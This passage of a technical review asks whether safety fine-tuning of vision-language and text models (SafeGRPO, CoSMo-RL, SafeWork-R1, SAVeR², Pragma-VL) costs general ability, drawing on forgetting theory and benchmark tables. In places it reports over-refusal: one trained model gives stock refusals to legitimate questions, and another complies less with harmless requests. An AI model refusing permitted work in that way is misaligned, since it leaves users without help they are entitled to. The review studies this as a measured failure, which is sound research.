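Data is "on-policy" when the model being trained generated it. Reinforcement learning with GRPO uses new on-policy answers at every step, while supervised fine-tuning usually uses answers from people or other models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also distinguishes the two methods by which distribution supplies the samples.

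An invented example shows why this could affect forgetting. A model responds to one harmful request with instructions 80% of the time, refusal A 15% of the time, refusal B 4.9% and refusal C 0.1%. Every refusal earns a reward of 1, and the instructions earn 0.

Suppose training stops the model from giving the instructions and leaves the refusals in their old proportions. The model then gives refusal A 75% of the time, B 24.5% and C 0.5%. Its KL divergence from the original model is $-\ln 0.2$, or about 1.61. Now suppose that supervised training uses refusal C as the only example and continues until the model always gives it. The divergence is then $-\ln 0.001$, or about 6.91. Both models always refuse, but the second model's divergence is more than four times as large.

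Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that the first outcome is the closest possible one. Let $p$ be the model's original distribution over answers, $S$ the set of rewarded answers, and $p_S$ the original distribution restricted to $S$ and rescaled to sum to 1. For any distribution $q$ that gives only rewarded answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_S) - \ln p(S)$$

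The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the divergence is smallest when $q$ equals $p_S$, the distribution left after discarding the unrewarded answers. A second theorem states that policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, converge to the closest rewarded policy that the model can represent. It assumes that the reward is 0 or 1 and that the set of possible models is convex. SafeGRPO's reward can take seven values, and large neural networks don't form a convex set, so the theorem makes small changes plausible for SafeGRPO but doesn't guarantee them.

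GRPO's KL penalty might also protect old abilities, and so might the fact that GRPO makes no reward-driven update when all the rollouts for a prompt score the same, whereas supervised fine-tuning keeps pushing the model toward the example answer even if the model already does well.

### Testing the explanation on text models

Shenfeld and colleagues compared forgetting under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter text-only model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools in separate experiments, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, instruction following and coding. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO without a KL penalty. As accuracy on the new task rose, the unrelated scores stayed nearly level under reinforcement learning but dropped under supervised fine-tuning. A model that controls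 a robot arm showed the same pattern.

Shenfeld and colleagues used the same prompts for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, and tried dozens of settings for each before comparing the best trade-offs. This tuning matters because a high learning rate can cause forgetting by itself, and several other comparisons, including the one by Rong and colleagues, used a learning rate ten times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning.

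Of the quantities tested, the best predictor of how much a model forgets was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task. In a small network trained to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, a curve based on this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting on a separate clothing-recognition task, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%.

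The KL penalty in safety RL measures drift only on safety prompts, but if Shenfeld and colleagues' result also holds there, small drift on those prompts predicts small losses elsewhere. Rong and colleagues don't report how far their models drifted, but they could measure it with little compute.

In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues could work out which correct labels were closest to the starting network's own outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is the strongest evidence that distance from the starting network's outputs matters more than the training algorithm.

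Another comparison separated the effect of training on the model's own answers from the effect of lowering the probability of wrong ones. An algorithm that reinforced the model's own correct answers and ignored its wrong ones preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. A method that lowered the probability of wrong answers written by another model caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. The first algorithm caused little forgetting even though it reinforces answers when all of them are correct, which is evidence against equal-score groups as the main explanation.

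### Testing it on vision-language models

In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a task that Qwen2.5-VL could not do at all. They cut photographs into nine tiles, shuffled the tiles and asked the model for the original order. They trained some models with GRPO and others with supervision on three kinds of example: bare answers, answers with reasoning written by GPT-4o, and answers with reasoning written by the GRPO-trained model. Among the benchmarks, RefCOCO asks a model to locate an object from a description, and DocVQA asks about scanned documents. The results for the 7B model follow.

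| Test | Before | GRPO | Supervised, bare answers | Supervised, GPT-4o reasoning | Supervised, GRPO model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tile puzzles | 0 | 75 | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| POPE | 86.2 | 86.0 | 16.3 | 74.1 | 83.1 |
| GQA | 60.4 | 60.3 | 21.7 | 53.5 | 57.0 |
| MMMU | 51.3 | 50.0 | 22.4 | 46.1 | 48.8 |
| RefCOCO | 90.0 | 89.4 | 32.9 | 52.5 | 81.4 |
| DocVQA | 94.4 | 94.4 | 67.1 | 92.1 | 93.5 |

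All four methods taught the puzzles, but only GRPO left the other scores almost unchanged, even though it ran for 27,360 steps and the others ran for 4,100 or fewer. The last two columns use the same algorithm, learning rate and task, and differ only in which model wrote the reasoning. Replacing GPT-4o's reasoning with the GRPO-trained model's recovered most of the loss in the other scores. The starting model also assigned a higher probability to the GRPO-trained model's text. Much of GRPO's advantage therefore seems to come from the text it trains on.

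Training on bare answers did by far the most harm. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way often replied to RefCOCO questions with a plain list of numbers, as in the puzzles, instead of a labelled box. The VLGuard baseline showed a very similar pattern of short answers, a changed output form and a collapse on unrelated tests, but Zhang and colleagues weren't training for safety, so this is only an analogy.

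It is less clear how recently the model must have generated the answers it trains on. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) describes severe forgetting after supervised training on answers sampled once from the starting model, so using text familiar to that model apparently does not always prevent forgetting. Resampling at the start of each epoch reduced it. But in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a fixed set of answers worked fairly well, perhaps because they were written by a model that had already learned the task. The same paper found that REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO, could resist forgetting equally well, which again suggests that the details of GRPO's advantage formula are not the main cause.

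Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closest to SafeGRPO's settings in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, with the same learning rate of $10^{-6}$, KL coefficient of 0.01 and eight rollouts. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven visual question-answering tasks in turn, using either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. After the last task, with prompts that asked for reasoning, the GRPO model's MMMU score had risen from 52.1 to 54.2, while the supervised model's had fallen to 40.1. On MMLU-Pro, a text-only test of knowledge and reasoning, the score rose from 47.5 to 48.3 with GRPO and fell to 30.6 with supervised fine-tuning.

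Training rewarded those models for correct answers to visual questions, so some of the gains may come from practice. SafeGRPO doesn't provide that practice. Reinforcement learning with the model's own answers also doesn't always preserve general scores. In the same study, a model trained with another algorithm, ReMax, which compares each sampled answer with the model's single most likely one, lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro.

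Lai and colleagues attribute the low forgetting under GRPO to its lack of updates on prompts where all rollouts score the same. But when they removed prompts on which the starting model never succeeded, forgetting on earlier tasks rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. If those prompts had contributed nothing, removing them should have made little difference. Some of them probably became solvable later in training, so the result doesn't refute the explanation, but it suggests that the explanation is incomplete.

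### When reinforcement learning forgets too

In *Taming the Implicit*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on a harder sequence of eight tasks, which began with specialist fields such as medicine and finance, moved on to reading text in images and to mathematics, and ended with operating software. The KL coefficient was again 0.01. The figures below are average drops in score on previously learned tasks, in points.

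| Method | After the text-reading task | After mathematics | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.14 | 39.38 | 10.54 |
| GRPO | 1.70 | 5.77 | 5.96 |
| ReMax | 9.44 | 11.66 | 12.74 |

GRPO forgot little while the tasks were similar, but much more once the type of task changed. By the end, ReMax had forgotten more than supervised fine-tuning. The supervised model had a higher final average across all tasks than GRPO (60.13 against 54.70) because it had learned more. GRPO may have forgotten little partly because it had learned less.

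These losses are in skills the model learned earlier in the same sequence, not in the general abilities it started with. Still, they suggest that forgetting depends on how much a model has to change, which may help explain why SafeGRPO and SaFeR-VLM gave such different results although both use GRPO. The models in the SafeGRPO study already averaged about 90 out of 100 for safety under attack, so they had little room to improve. The models in the SaFeR-VLM study started with safety scores below 50 and gained more than 30 points. This explanation is a conjecture, because the two studies measured safety differently and used different rewards, data and base models, but it fits the finding that forgetting grows with distance from the starting model.

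### Does the KL penalty do the work?

The experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues had no KL penalty and showed little forgetting, so the penalty can't be essential in general. Lai and colleagues tested its contribution directly by removing it. Average accuracy on the seven training tasks barely changed, at 59.5 against 60.0. But training became unstable late in the sequence, and they had to restart it from earlier checkpoints several times. On general benchmarks, with prompts that asked for reasoning, the penalty made more of a difference:

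| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | GRPO without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 52.1 | 54.2 | 52.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.5 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| POPE | 86.6 | 88.5 | 74.2 |

Lai and colleagues conclude that the penalty mainly stabilises training and is not the main protection against forgetting. That conclusion is fair for the training tasks but too strong for general ability, given a 12.4-point fall on POPE. The same model scored 87.6 on POPE when it answered without reasoning, above its starting score of 82.2, so it could still recognise the objects. The errors appeared when it reasoned first. A safety-trained model that always reasons before it answers could have the same problem.

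In *SafeCap*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used RL on safety prompts to train four models to describe an image before answering, with eight rollouts and no KL penalty. In the answer format used for training, each model's average score on six vision benchmarks changed by between −0.1 and +7.1 points. Safety RL can therefore avoid a collapse in general scores without a KL penalty.

Ma and colleagues also ran SafeGRPO, a rare independent check on it. They trained Qwen3.5-4B-Base on the data from Rong and colleagues for 200 steps, once with each method, and tested the results on the same six vision benchmarks.

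| Method | Average, answering directly | Average, describing the image first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.34 | 53.13 |
| SafeGRPO | 52.11 | 50.56 |
| SafeCap | 49.19 | 51.34 |

In Ma and colleagues' tests, SafeGRPO lowered the average score by 1.23 points when the model answered directly and by 2.57 when it described the image first. These losses are much smaller than those of the supervised baselines, but Rong and colleagues found gains. The two studies used different base models and mostly different benchmarks, and Ma and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method. It is safer to say that SafeGRPO roughly preserves general scores than that it improves them.

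SafeCap's larger drop in direct answers, 4.15 points, would be expected if a KL penalty protects abilities that training doesn't exercise. But SafeCap also uses a different reward and trains only the describe-first format, and either could explain the drop.

### What the SafeGRPO comparison cannot show

Rong and colleagues compare whole training recipes, so a gap of 20 or 60 points between them can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. SafeGRPO differs from the two supervised baselines in its algorithm, prompts, learning rate, output format and the source of its answers. The VLGuard baseline is trained on short replies, and the Think-in-Safety baseline on another model's reasoning. SafeGRPO gives the model a detailed prompt and reinforces its own reasoning, in a format that a program checks on every rollout. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that much of the gap could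 come from the answers the supervised models imitated.

Researchers could use the same method to separate these causes. They would collect the correct rollouts from a SafeGRPO run, use them for supervised fine-tuning of the starting model, and compare general scores at an equal level of safety. If most of the gap disappeared, it would be mostly due to the source of the answers, and developers could get much of the benefit without running reinforcement learning on every new model.

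The small gains also lack a control. Rong and colleagues trained one version of the 8B model with only the tag reward and another with only the behaviour reward, but report only safety scores for both. General scores for those versions, and for a model rewarded only for format, would help show whether any of the improvement came from learning about safety.

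## What can be concluded when general tasks are trained alongside safety?

SafeGRPO trains only on safety prompts, so practice on general questions can't explain its small gains in general performance. Many developers instead mix safety prompts with mathematics, science and ordinary instructions. Ding and colleagues did this when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B with a method called CoSMo-RL. The model's average safety score rose from 63.4 to 85.2, and its average on five general benchmarks rose from 61.2 to 68.9. Because the model also received a great deal of general training, and no comparison separates the effects of the two, these results can't show whether safety training alone would harm general performance.

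### How CoSMo-RL trains a model

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions from stronger "teacher" models. Some teachers accept only text, so Ding and colleagues turn each image into a structured description for the teacher to work from. They filter out incorrect solutions. This stage teaches the model to reason at length before it answers.

Reinforcement learning follows in two stages, the first on general tasks alone and the second on general tasks mixed with safety prompts and "value" prompts about ethical and cultural conflicts. Ding and colleagues put general training first because models often lose safe behavior when they are later trained on long, complex problems. They also expect a more capable model to handle risky requests better.

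The reward is a weighted sum of four terms:

| Term | What it favours | What scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Visual focus | Mentioning the key elements of the image | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
| Helpful | Accurate, informative answers, with caution where there is risk | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
| Format | Reasoning and answer in the required structure | A pattern-matching program |
| Task-aware | Safety, values, knowledge or general quality, depending on the prompt | A specialised reward model for the first three, Qwen2.5-VL-72B for general quality |

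Ding and colleagues keep the reward weights similar in size but don't report their values. Unlike SafeGRPO's reward, theirs directly rewards accuracy on harmless questions. To build the knowledge reward model, they collected about 120,000 questions and trained it to score correct, confident answers above lucky guesses. One weakness is that Qwen2.5-VL-72B is both the starting model for training and the judge for much of the reward, so the trained model and its judge may misread the same charts.

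The optimizer is called Clipped Policy Gradient Optimization with Policy Drift (CPGD). The advantage $A$ is an answer's reward minus the average reward for that prompt, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Leaving out the clipping, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A(x,y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)}\right] - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

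where $\pi_\theta$ is the model under training, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the current rollouts, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty on drift. GRPO uses the probability ratio itself, not its logarithm. If the probability of a bad token has tripled since the model wrote it, GRPO's correction triples as well, while CPGD's stays the same size. This should make training steadier.

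CPGD's drift penalty measures distance from the model that generated the latest rollouts, while the usual penalty in GRPO measures distance from a fixed reference model. CPGD's penalty keeps each update small, but many small updates can still move the model far from Qwen2.5-VL-72B. If CoSMo-RL preserves general abilities, the general tasks are a more likely reason than the penalty.

### What improved

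Ding and colleagues applied the method to two other vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-78B. Besides the tests already described, they used OlympiadBench, a set of competition-level science problems in English and Chinese, and GAOKAO-MM, which draws on China's university entrance exam.

| Benchmark | Qwen 72B before | Qwen 72B after | Qwen 7B before | Qwen 7B after | InternVL3 before | InternVL3 after |
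|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 67.2 | 70.9 | 49.6 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| MathVista | 74.8 | 76.1 | 66.2 | 71.2 | 74.3 | 74.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 40.4 | 59.9 | 23.2 | 27.5 | 44.6 | 52.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5 | 59.6 | 30.3 | 30.3 | 48.5 | 57.1 |
| GAOKAO-MM | 73.1 | 78.2 | 51.2 | 76.2 | 69.7 | 71.8 |

No score fell, but much of each model's gain comes from a single benchmark. OlympiadBench accounts for half of the 72B model's total improvement, and without it the average gain drops from 7.7 points to 4.8. GAOKAO-MM accounts for more than half of the 7B model's total improvement.

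InternVL3's scores were essentially unchanged on MMMU (up 0.4 points) and MathVista (up 0.1). Its large gains came on OlympiadBench and on GPQA Diamond, which has no images. The model may have learned to reason longer in words without getting better at reading images. Ding and colleagues also converted some of its training data from images to plain text, which may have contributed.

The 72B model's OlympiadBench score is uncertain because it is 59.9 in the main results but 64.25 for the full model in a later table of the same paper. The two tables also have different scores for GAOKAO-MM (78.2 and 79.93) and FLAMES, a Chinese test of values, where the difference is much larger (65.3 and 82.82). The MMMU scores match. Ding and colleagues don't explain the differences. The OlympiadBench gain is large with either score, but the 4.35-point difference between the two scores is bigger than the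 model's gain on MMMU or MathVista.

### The fall in instruction following

The 72B model's score fell from 86.3% to 74.9% on IFEval, a text-only test of whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

Ding and colleagues call this "no significant drop" in their results section, but in their discussion they report tensions between safety and general capability, "especially instruction following". The second description fits the numbers better. IFEval has roughly 500 prompts, so the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 2.4 points, and the fall is more than four times that.

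Safety training may not have caused the fall, however, because long reasoning can also hurt instruction following. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) reports that 13 of 14 models scored lower on IFEval when the prompt told them to reason step by step. *DecIF* (2025) reports lower IFEval scores for models trained on long reasoning examples than for those trained without them. Reinforcement learning alone seems to do less damage. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to reason and use tools lowered its score from 62.4 to 59.8. CoSMo-RL's supervised stage could therefore account for much of the fall, but no IFEval score from the middle of the pipeline has been published to confirm this.

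### SafeWork-R1 is not a second confirmation

*SafeWork-R1* (2025), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a very similar model. Its training starts from Qwen2.5-VL-72B and uses the same supervised stage, two reinforcement learning stages, four-part reward and optimizer. Two more stages follow, one to shorten the model's answers and one to train it to search for information and state how confident it is.

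The two papers come from overlapping teams: at least six of the ten people who wrote the CoSMo-RL paper also worked on SafeWork-R1. For the 72B models, the five general scores and both IFEval figures are identical to the last decimal. Only three safety scores differ:

| Safety benchmark | CoSMo-R1 | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| MSSBench | 70.9 | 74.8 |
| SIUO | 79.6 | 90.5 |

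For the 7B model, InternVL3 and a text-only DeepSeek model, every score that both papers report is the same, including the safety scores.

The differing safety scores suggest two versions of the 72B model, perhaps from before and after the extra stages. But all six general scores match to a tenth of a point, which is unlikely after two more stages of reinforcement learning, so the papers probably share one set of general measurements. The *SafeWork-R1* model card lists only one 72B model and does not list CoSMo-R1. The general scores count as one piece of evidence, whether or not the two names refer to the same weights.

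The overlap also makes it unclear which training produced the gains. *SafeWork-R1* states that its 7B model went through all four stages after the base model, while Ding and colleagues attribute the same scores to CoSMo-RL. If the scores come from the fully trained model, they also reflect the later stages, one of which also rewards correct answers to general questions.

The Shanghai report's headline figure, an average improvement of 13.45% over seven general benchmarks, should also be read with care. It appears to be an average of relative changes, so a 48% rise on OlympiadBench outweighs a 13% fall on IFEval.

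### Why the gains don't measure the cost of safety

Between the "before" and "after" scores, the 72B model was trained on values and safety, and on general tasks in both stages of reinforcement learning. It also learned to reason at length and adopted a fixed answer format. The change in scores combines the effects of all of these.

The supervised stage may well explain the largest gains. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (2025) finds that fine-tuning vision-language models on long reasoning examples, without any safety training, helps most on difficult benchmarks. CoSMo-RL's results on the 72B model follow the same pattern, with a gain of 19.5 points on OlympiadBench but only 1.3 on MathVista.

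The DeepSeek model had already learned long reasoning from a stronger model, so the Shanghai team skipped the supervised stage. Its GPQA Diamond score fell from 59.1 to 58.1, whereas the two large vision-language models, which went through that stage, gained 9.1 and 8.6 points. All three finished between 57 and 60. These results suggest that the supervised stage produced most of the vision-language models' GPQA gains, although the three models differ in other ways. Reinforcement learning probably helped on other tests, since the DeepSeek model rose from 67.1 to 74.2 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

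Ding and colleagues could test this directly, because they have a version of the 72B model that had only the supervised stage. They print example replies from it but give no general scores.

Measuring the effect of safety training requires a separate test. The simplest would start from the model produced by the first, general stage of reinforcement learning and run the second stage twice, once as published and once without the safety and value prompts and their reward terms. Both resulting models should answer the benchmarks in the same format, and repeating the runs with different random seeds would show how much scores vary by chance. The published results don't show whether the model trained without the safety and value components would score above or below the published model's average of 68.9.

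Adding any second subject can interfere with the first, so a loss in general ability under this design may not be due to safety itself. In *CARE-RL* (2026), training the text model Qwen3-4B only on chat lowered its mathematics average from 53.5 to 51.6, and training it only on mathematics lowered instruction following from 28.7 to 27.6. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) finds that GRPO on a mixture of four domains performs worse than training on each domain separately. But in *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), a model trained on several domains did better than a mathematics-only model on 16 of 30 competition problems and worse on 11. A third run, with an unrelated harmless subject in place of safety, would show whether any loss came from safety or from dividing the training.

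Outsiders would struggle to run these tests because the training data aren't public. In *SafeRI*, Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured an average safety score of 90.11 for the released SafeWork-R1, but they say they can't make a controlled comparison with their own method because SafeWork-R1 uses a different base model and non-public data. SafeRI's project leader, Wenqi Shao, also worked on CoSMo-RL and SafeWork-R1.

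### Has anyone run the control?

The closest test uses text-only models. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 base models with GRPO on a mixture of safety and general prompts, and compared them with models trained on 5,000 general prompts with no safety reward. At 4 billion parameters, the model trained without safety had a safety score 13.2 points lower and almost the same general score. The 1.7-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern.

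Zhao and colleagues provide the best available evidence that safety prompts can be added to a general training mixture with little loss of general ability. But they test at most 300 questions per benchmark, so they could miss a difference of a point or two, and they use only text-only models, so their results don't show how this training affects image understanding.

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen3-VL on refusals, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and ordinary examples of grounding, the skill of locating objects in an image. Removing the ordinary examples left grounding intact because some of the harmless prompts still exercised it. This suggests that a safety dataset can protect a visual skill by including harmless uses of it. But every published variant keeps some safety data, so none can serve as a control for the effect of safety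 training.

Sun and colleagues likewise test their text-only method without the general data, not without the safety data. They do, however, build the comparison with a reasoning-only update into the training itself. When the safety gradient $g_s$ points against the reasoning gradient $g_r$, they replace it with

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r \rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

which removes the part that opposes reasoning. For example, if $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-0.6, 0.8)$, the inner product is −0.6 and the corrected safety gradient is $(0, 0.8)$. For small steps, the safety update then no longer lowers performance on the reasoning data, but skills missing from those data, such as perception, get no such protection.

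No published study appears to have run the control on a vision-language model trained with safety RL. This gap also affects other methods that train on both safety and general tasks, such as Pragma-VL.

### The case for judging the total

Ding and colleagues reasonably reply that the safety tax arises because developers add safety by fine-tuning a finished model, and that training safety and capability together avoids it. On this view, the score of a model trained without safety matters little because nobody intends to release that model. *SafeWork-R1* similarly argues that joint training lets safety and capability improve together if the base model is already strong.

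Joint training is also common practice. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in 21 environments, including one for over-refusal and one for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), safety makes up a fixed 5% of one model's training mixture.

For someone choosing between Qwen2.5-VL-72B and the released SafeWork-R1, the overall difference matters, whatever its cause. SafeWork-R1 is much safer and scores higher on all five general benchmarks, but it is worse at following precise instructions. CoSMo-RL also shows that a developer can make a large vision-language model much safer without lowering these five scores. That conclusion does not require a control.

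A developer deciding how much safety data to include needs more than a total score, because a rising total can hide a loss that a different mixture would avoid. Even with safety data at 5% of the mixture, Beam's reinforcement learning raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and cut compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. The next training stage recovered most of that compliance but lost about half of the gain in refusals. Reporting each stage separately made this trade-off visible. Reporting general visual benchmarks the same way would be an easy first step for CoSMo-RL.

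## Does mathematical reasoning about images get worse?

Some of the first large losses that researchers measured after safety training were in mathematics and science, so they had more reason to expect damage to mathematical reasoning than to most other abilities. Those losses came from supervised fine-tuning of text-only models. When the problems include images, the effect depends heavily on the training method. In the most detailed comparison on one vision-language model, safety RL left the MathVista score almost unchanged, while DPO lowered it by 5 to 19 points.

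### The first losses, in text-only models

In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues started from s1.1-32B, a text-only model that other researchers had already trained to reason at length. They fine-tuned all of its weights for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses, using two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every example has the same one-line chain of thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the responses follow long chains of thought that vary with the request.

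They tested the results on AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |

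DirectRefusal made the model very safe, but it then scored lower on all three tests than it had before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered scores by only 7 points on average, but it removed only about half of the harmful answers. On another reasoning model, LIMO, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8 points and didn't reduce harmful answers.

A third model, a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, lost only 1 point on GPQA after training on SafeChain. The reasoning in SafeChain came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suggest that training on familiar text does less damage. Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments on forgetting later supported a similar idea.

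A loss was likely in this study because the training data had no harmless requests and no mathematics, and the learning rate was 50 times the one Rong and colleagues used for SafeGRPO. Huang and colleagues also point out that they used no reinforcement learning, so their result might not apply to it.

### Smaller losses with reinforcement learning

Sun and colleagues later reported much smaller changes with SAVeR², their reinforcement learning method for text-only models. They first fine-tune the model on just 100 safety examples. They then train it with GRPO on a mixture of harmful requests and reasoning problems, adding harmless requests to reduce over-refusal.

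Four safety rewards favour explicitly assessing safety in the reasoning, avoiding harmful content, giving an answer that agrees with the reasoning, and offering useful advice. The paper calls these rewards verifiable, but GPT-4o assigns the scores using guidelines that another model writes for each prompt. The mathematics and code rewards are verifiable in a stricter sense because a program checks the final answer or runs the code.

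Sun and colleagues compared SAVeR² with ordinary GRPO using a single safety reward. The figures are averages over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge:

| Model size | Before | GRPO, single safety reward | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.94 | 44.21 | 47.39 |
| 7B | 65.50 | 61.75 | 64.82 |
| 14B | 73.35 | 72.49 | 73.84 |

Even the simpler GRPO runs lost less than 4 points, compared with 31 for DirectRefusal, although the models and most of the tests differ. With SAVeR², MATH-500 scores changed by −2.0, +0.3 and −0.8 points, in order of increasing model size. AIME scores changed by at most one problem out of 30.

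The abstract's description of the method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax" is fair for mathematics but too strong overall. The 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.76 to 33.73. A 671-billion-parameter version lost 1.3 points on the knowledge test MMLU, the only general score reported for it.

For the 7B model, Sun and colleagues also removed the reasoning data and, separately, the gradient projection that keeps safety updates from opposing reasoning updates. The MATH-500 score fell from 93.06 to 90.60 in each case. This drop of about 12 problems out of 500 could be due to chance.

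### How Pragma-VL trains a vision-language model

Wen and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on mathematics with images, because they tested several training methods on the same model. Their own method, Pragma-VL, begins with a dataset called PragmaSafe. Six vision-language models answered each question in the dataset, and GPT-4o rated every answer from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. About 43% of the dataset's 122,961 items are general, from sources including MathV360K, a collection of mathematics questions with images.

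The first training stage is the grouping of images by risk severity in the vision encoder. It uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \frac{-1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p / \tau)}{\sum_{k \in A(i)} \exp(z_i \cdot z_k / \tau)}$$

where $z_i$ is the encoder's vector for image $i$, $P(i)$ is the set of images in the batch with the same risk severity, $A(i)$ is the set of images it is compared with, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. Harmless images from ScienceQA and VQAv2 form a single "zero-risk" class, so the loss pulls a science diagram towards a photograph of a kitchen, which could blur differences that matter in mathematics.

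The second stage is supervised fine-tuning on 9,772 highly rated answers, including 986 to questions about what could be harmful in an image. The paper is inconsistent about whether this stage also updates the vision encoder.

Wen and colleagues then train a reward model to predict the helpfulness score, the harmlessness score and a weighted sum of the two. For each question, GPT-4o picks the weights from five pairs, from (1, 0), for helpfulness only, to (0, 1), for harmlessness only. They then adjust the weights slightly, depending on how consistent GPT-4o's repeated ratings were.

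If a user asks for an angle in a drawn triangle and the weights are (1, 0), a complete and correct solution earns 2 under the rating instructions, while a wrong answer or an unexplained refusal earns −1. For a request for bomb-making instructions, with weights (0, 1), a refusal that explains the danger and offers a safe alternative earns 2, an unexplained refusal earns 0, and providing the instructions earns −2. Unlike the SafeGRPO reward, this one can penalise a wrong answer to a harmless question, but only if the reward model detects the error on its own. The reward model also starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models that Wen and colleagues train, so, as with CoSMo-RL, the two may miss the same errors.

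The last stage trains the model with GRPO on 20,000 prompts. Of these, 40% are safety-critical, 40% come from preference data and 20% are general questions. The model writes 32 answers to each prompt, and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 discourages drift from the supervised model.

When Wen and colleagues replaced their reward model with one that predicted only a single score, GRPO produced a model that gave stock refusals to both harmful and legitimate questions. Its answers won only 8% of helpfulness comparisons with the original model on the SPA-VL benchmark. They don't report how that model did on mathematics.

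### What happened to MathVista

The table compares Pragma-VL with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, all starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its benchmarks include TextVQA, which has questions about writing in photographs, and VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people. The "harm" version of BeaverTails-V contains judgements of which answer is safer, and the "help" version contains judgements of which is more helpful.

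| Training | GQA | ScienceQA | TextVQA | VizWiz | VQAv2 | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.74 | 88.48 | 83.75 | 72.53 | 83.60 | 67.8 |
| Pragma-VL | 61.42 | 89.06 | 83.75 | 78.90 | 84.20 | 67.2 |
| SFT on PragmaSafe | 59.57 | 89.01 | 81.83 | 68.64 | 81.29 | 66.5 |
| DPO on PragmaSafe | 61.23 | 88.86 | 83.94 | 73.81 | 83.84 | 52.4 |
| DPO on BeaverTails-V, harm | 56.25 | 85.93 | 78.32 | 64.26 | 80.31 | 51.8 |
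| DPO on BeaverTails-V, help | 59.57 | 86.06 | 82.84 | 68.85 | 81.97 | 48.4 |
| DPO on SPA-VL | 57.61 | 86.32 | 80.31 | 71.65 | 82.99 | 62.6 |
| DPO on MM-RLHF | 59.03 | 87.45 | 83.26 | 68.07 | 82.09 | 50.7 |

After DPO on PragmaSafe, the model lost 15.4 points on MathVista but gained 0.2 to 1.3 points on each of the other five benchmarks. Its average over all six fell by only 2.1 points, from 76.2 to 74.0. Without MathVista, the average rose from 77.8 to 78.3. A developer who tested only everyday visual questions and school science would have missed the loss on MathVista.

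This loss is too large to be chance. *MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) released answers for only 1,000 of its 6,141 questions, so the loss is probably 154 questions. The standard error of the difference between two scores on 1,000 questions is about 2 points, so Pragma-VL's loss of 0.6 points and the supervised model's loss of 1.3 could easily be noise.

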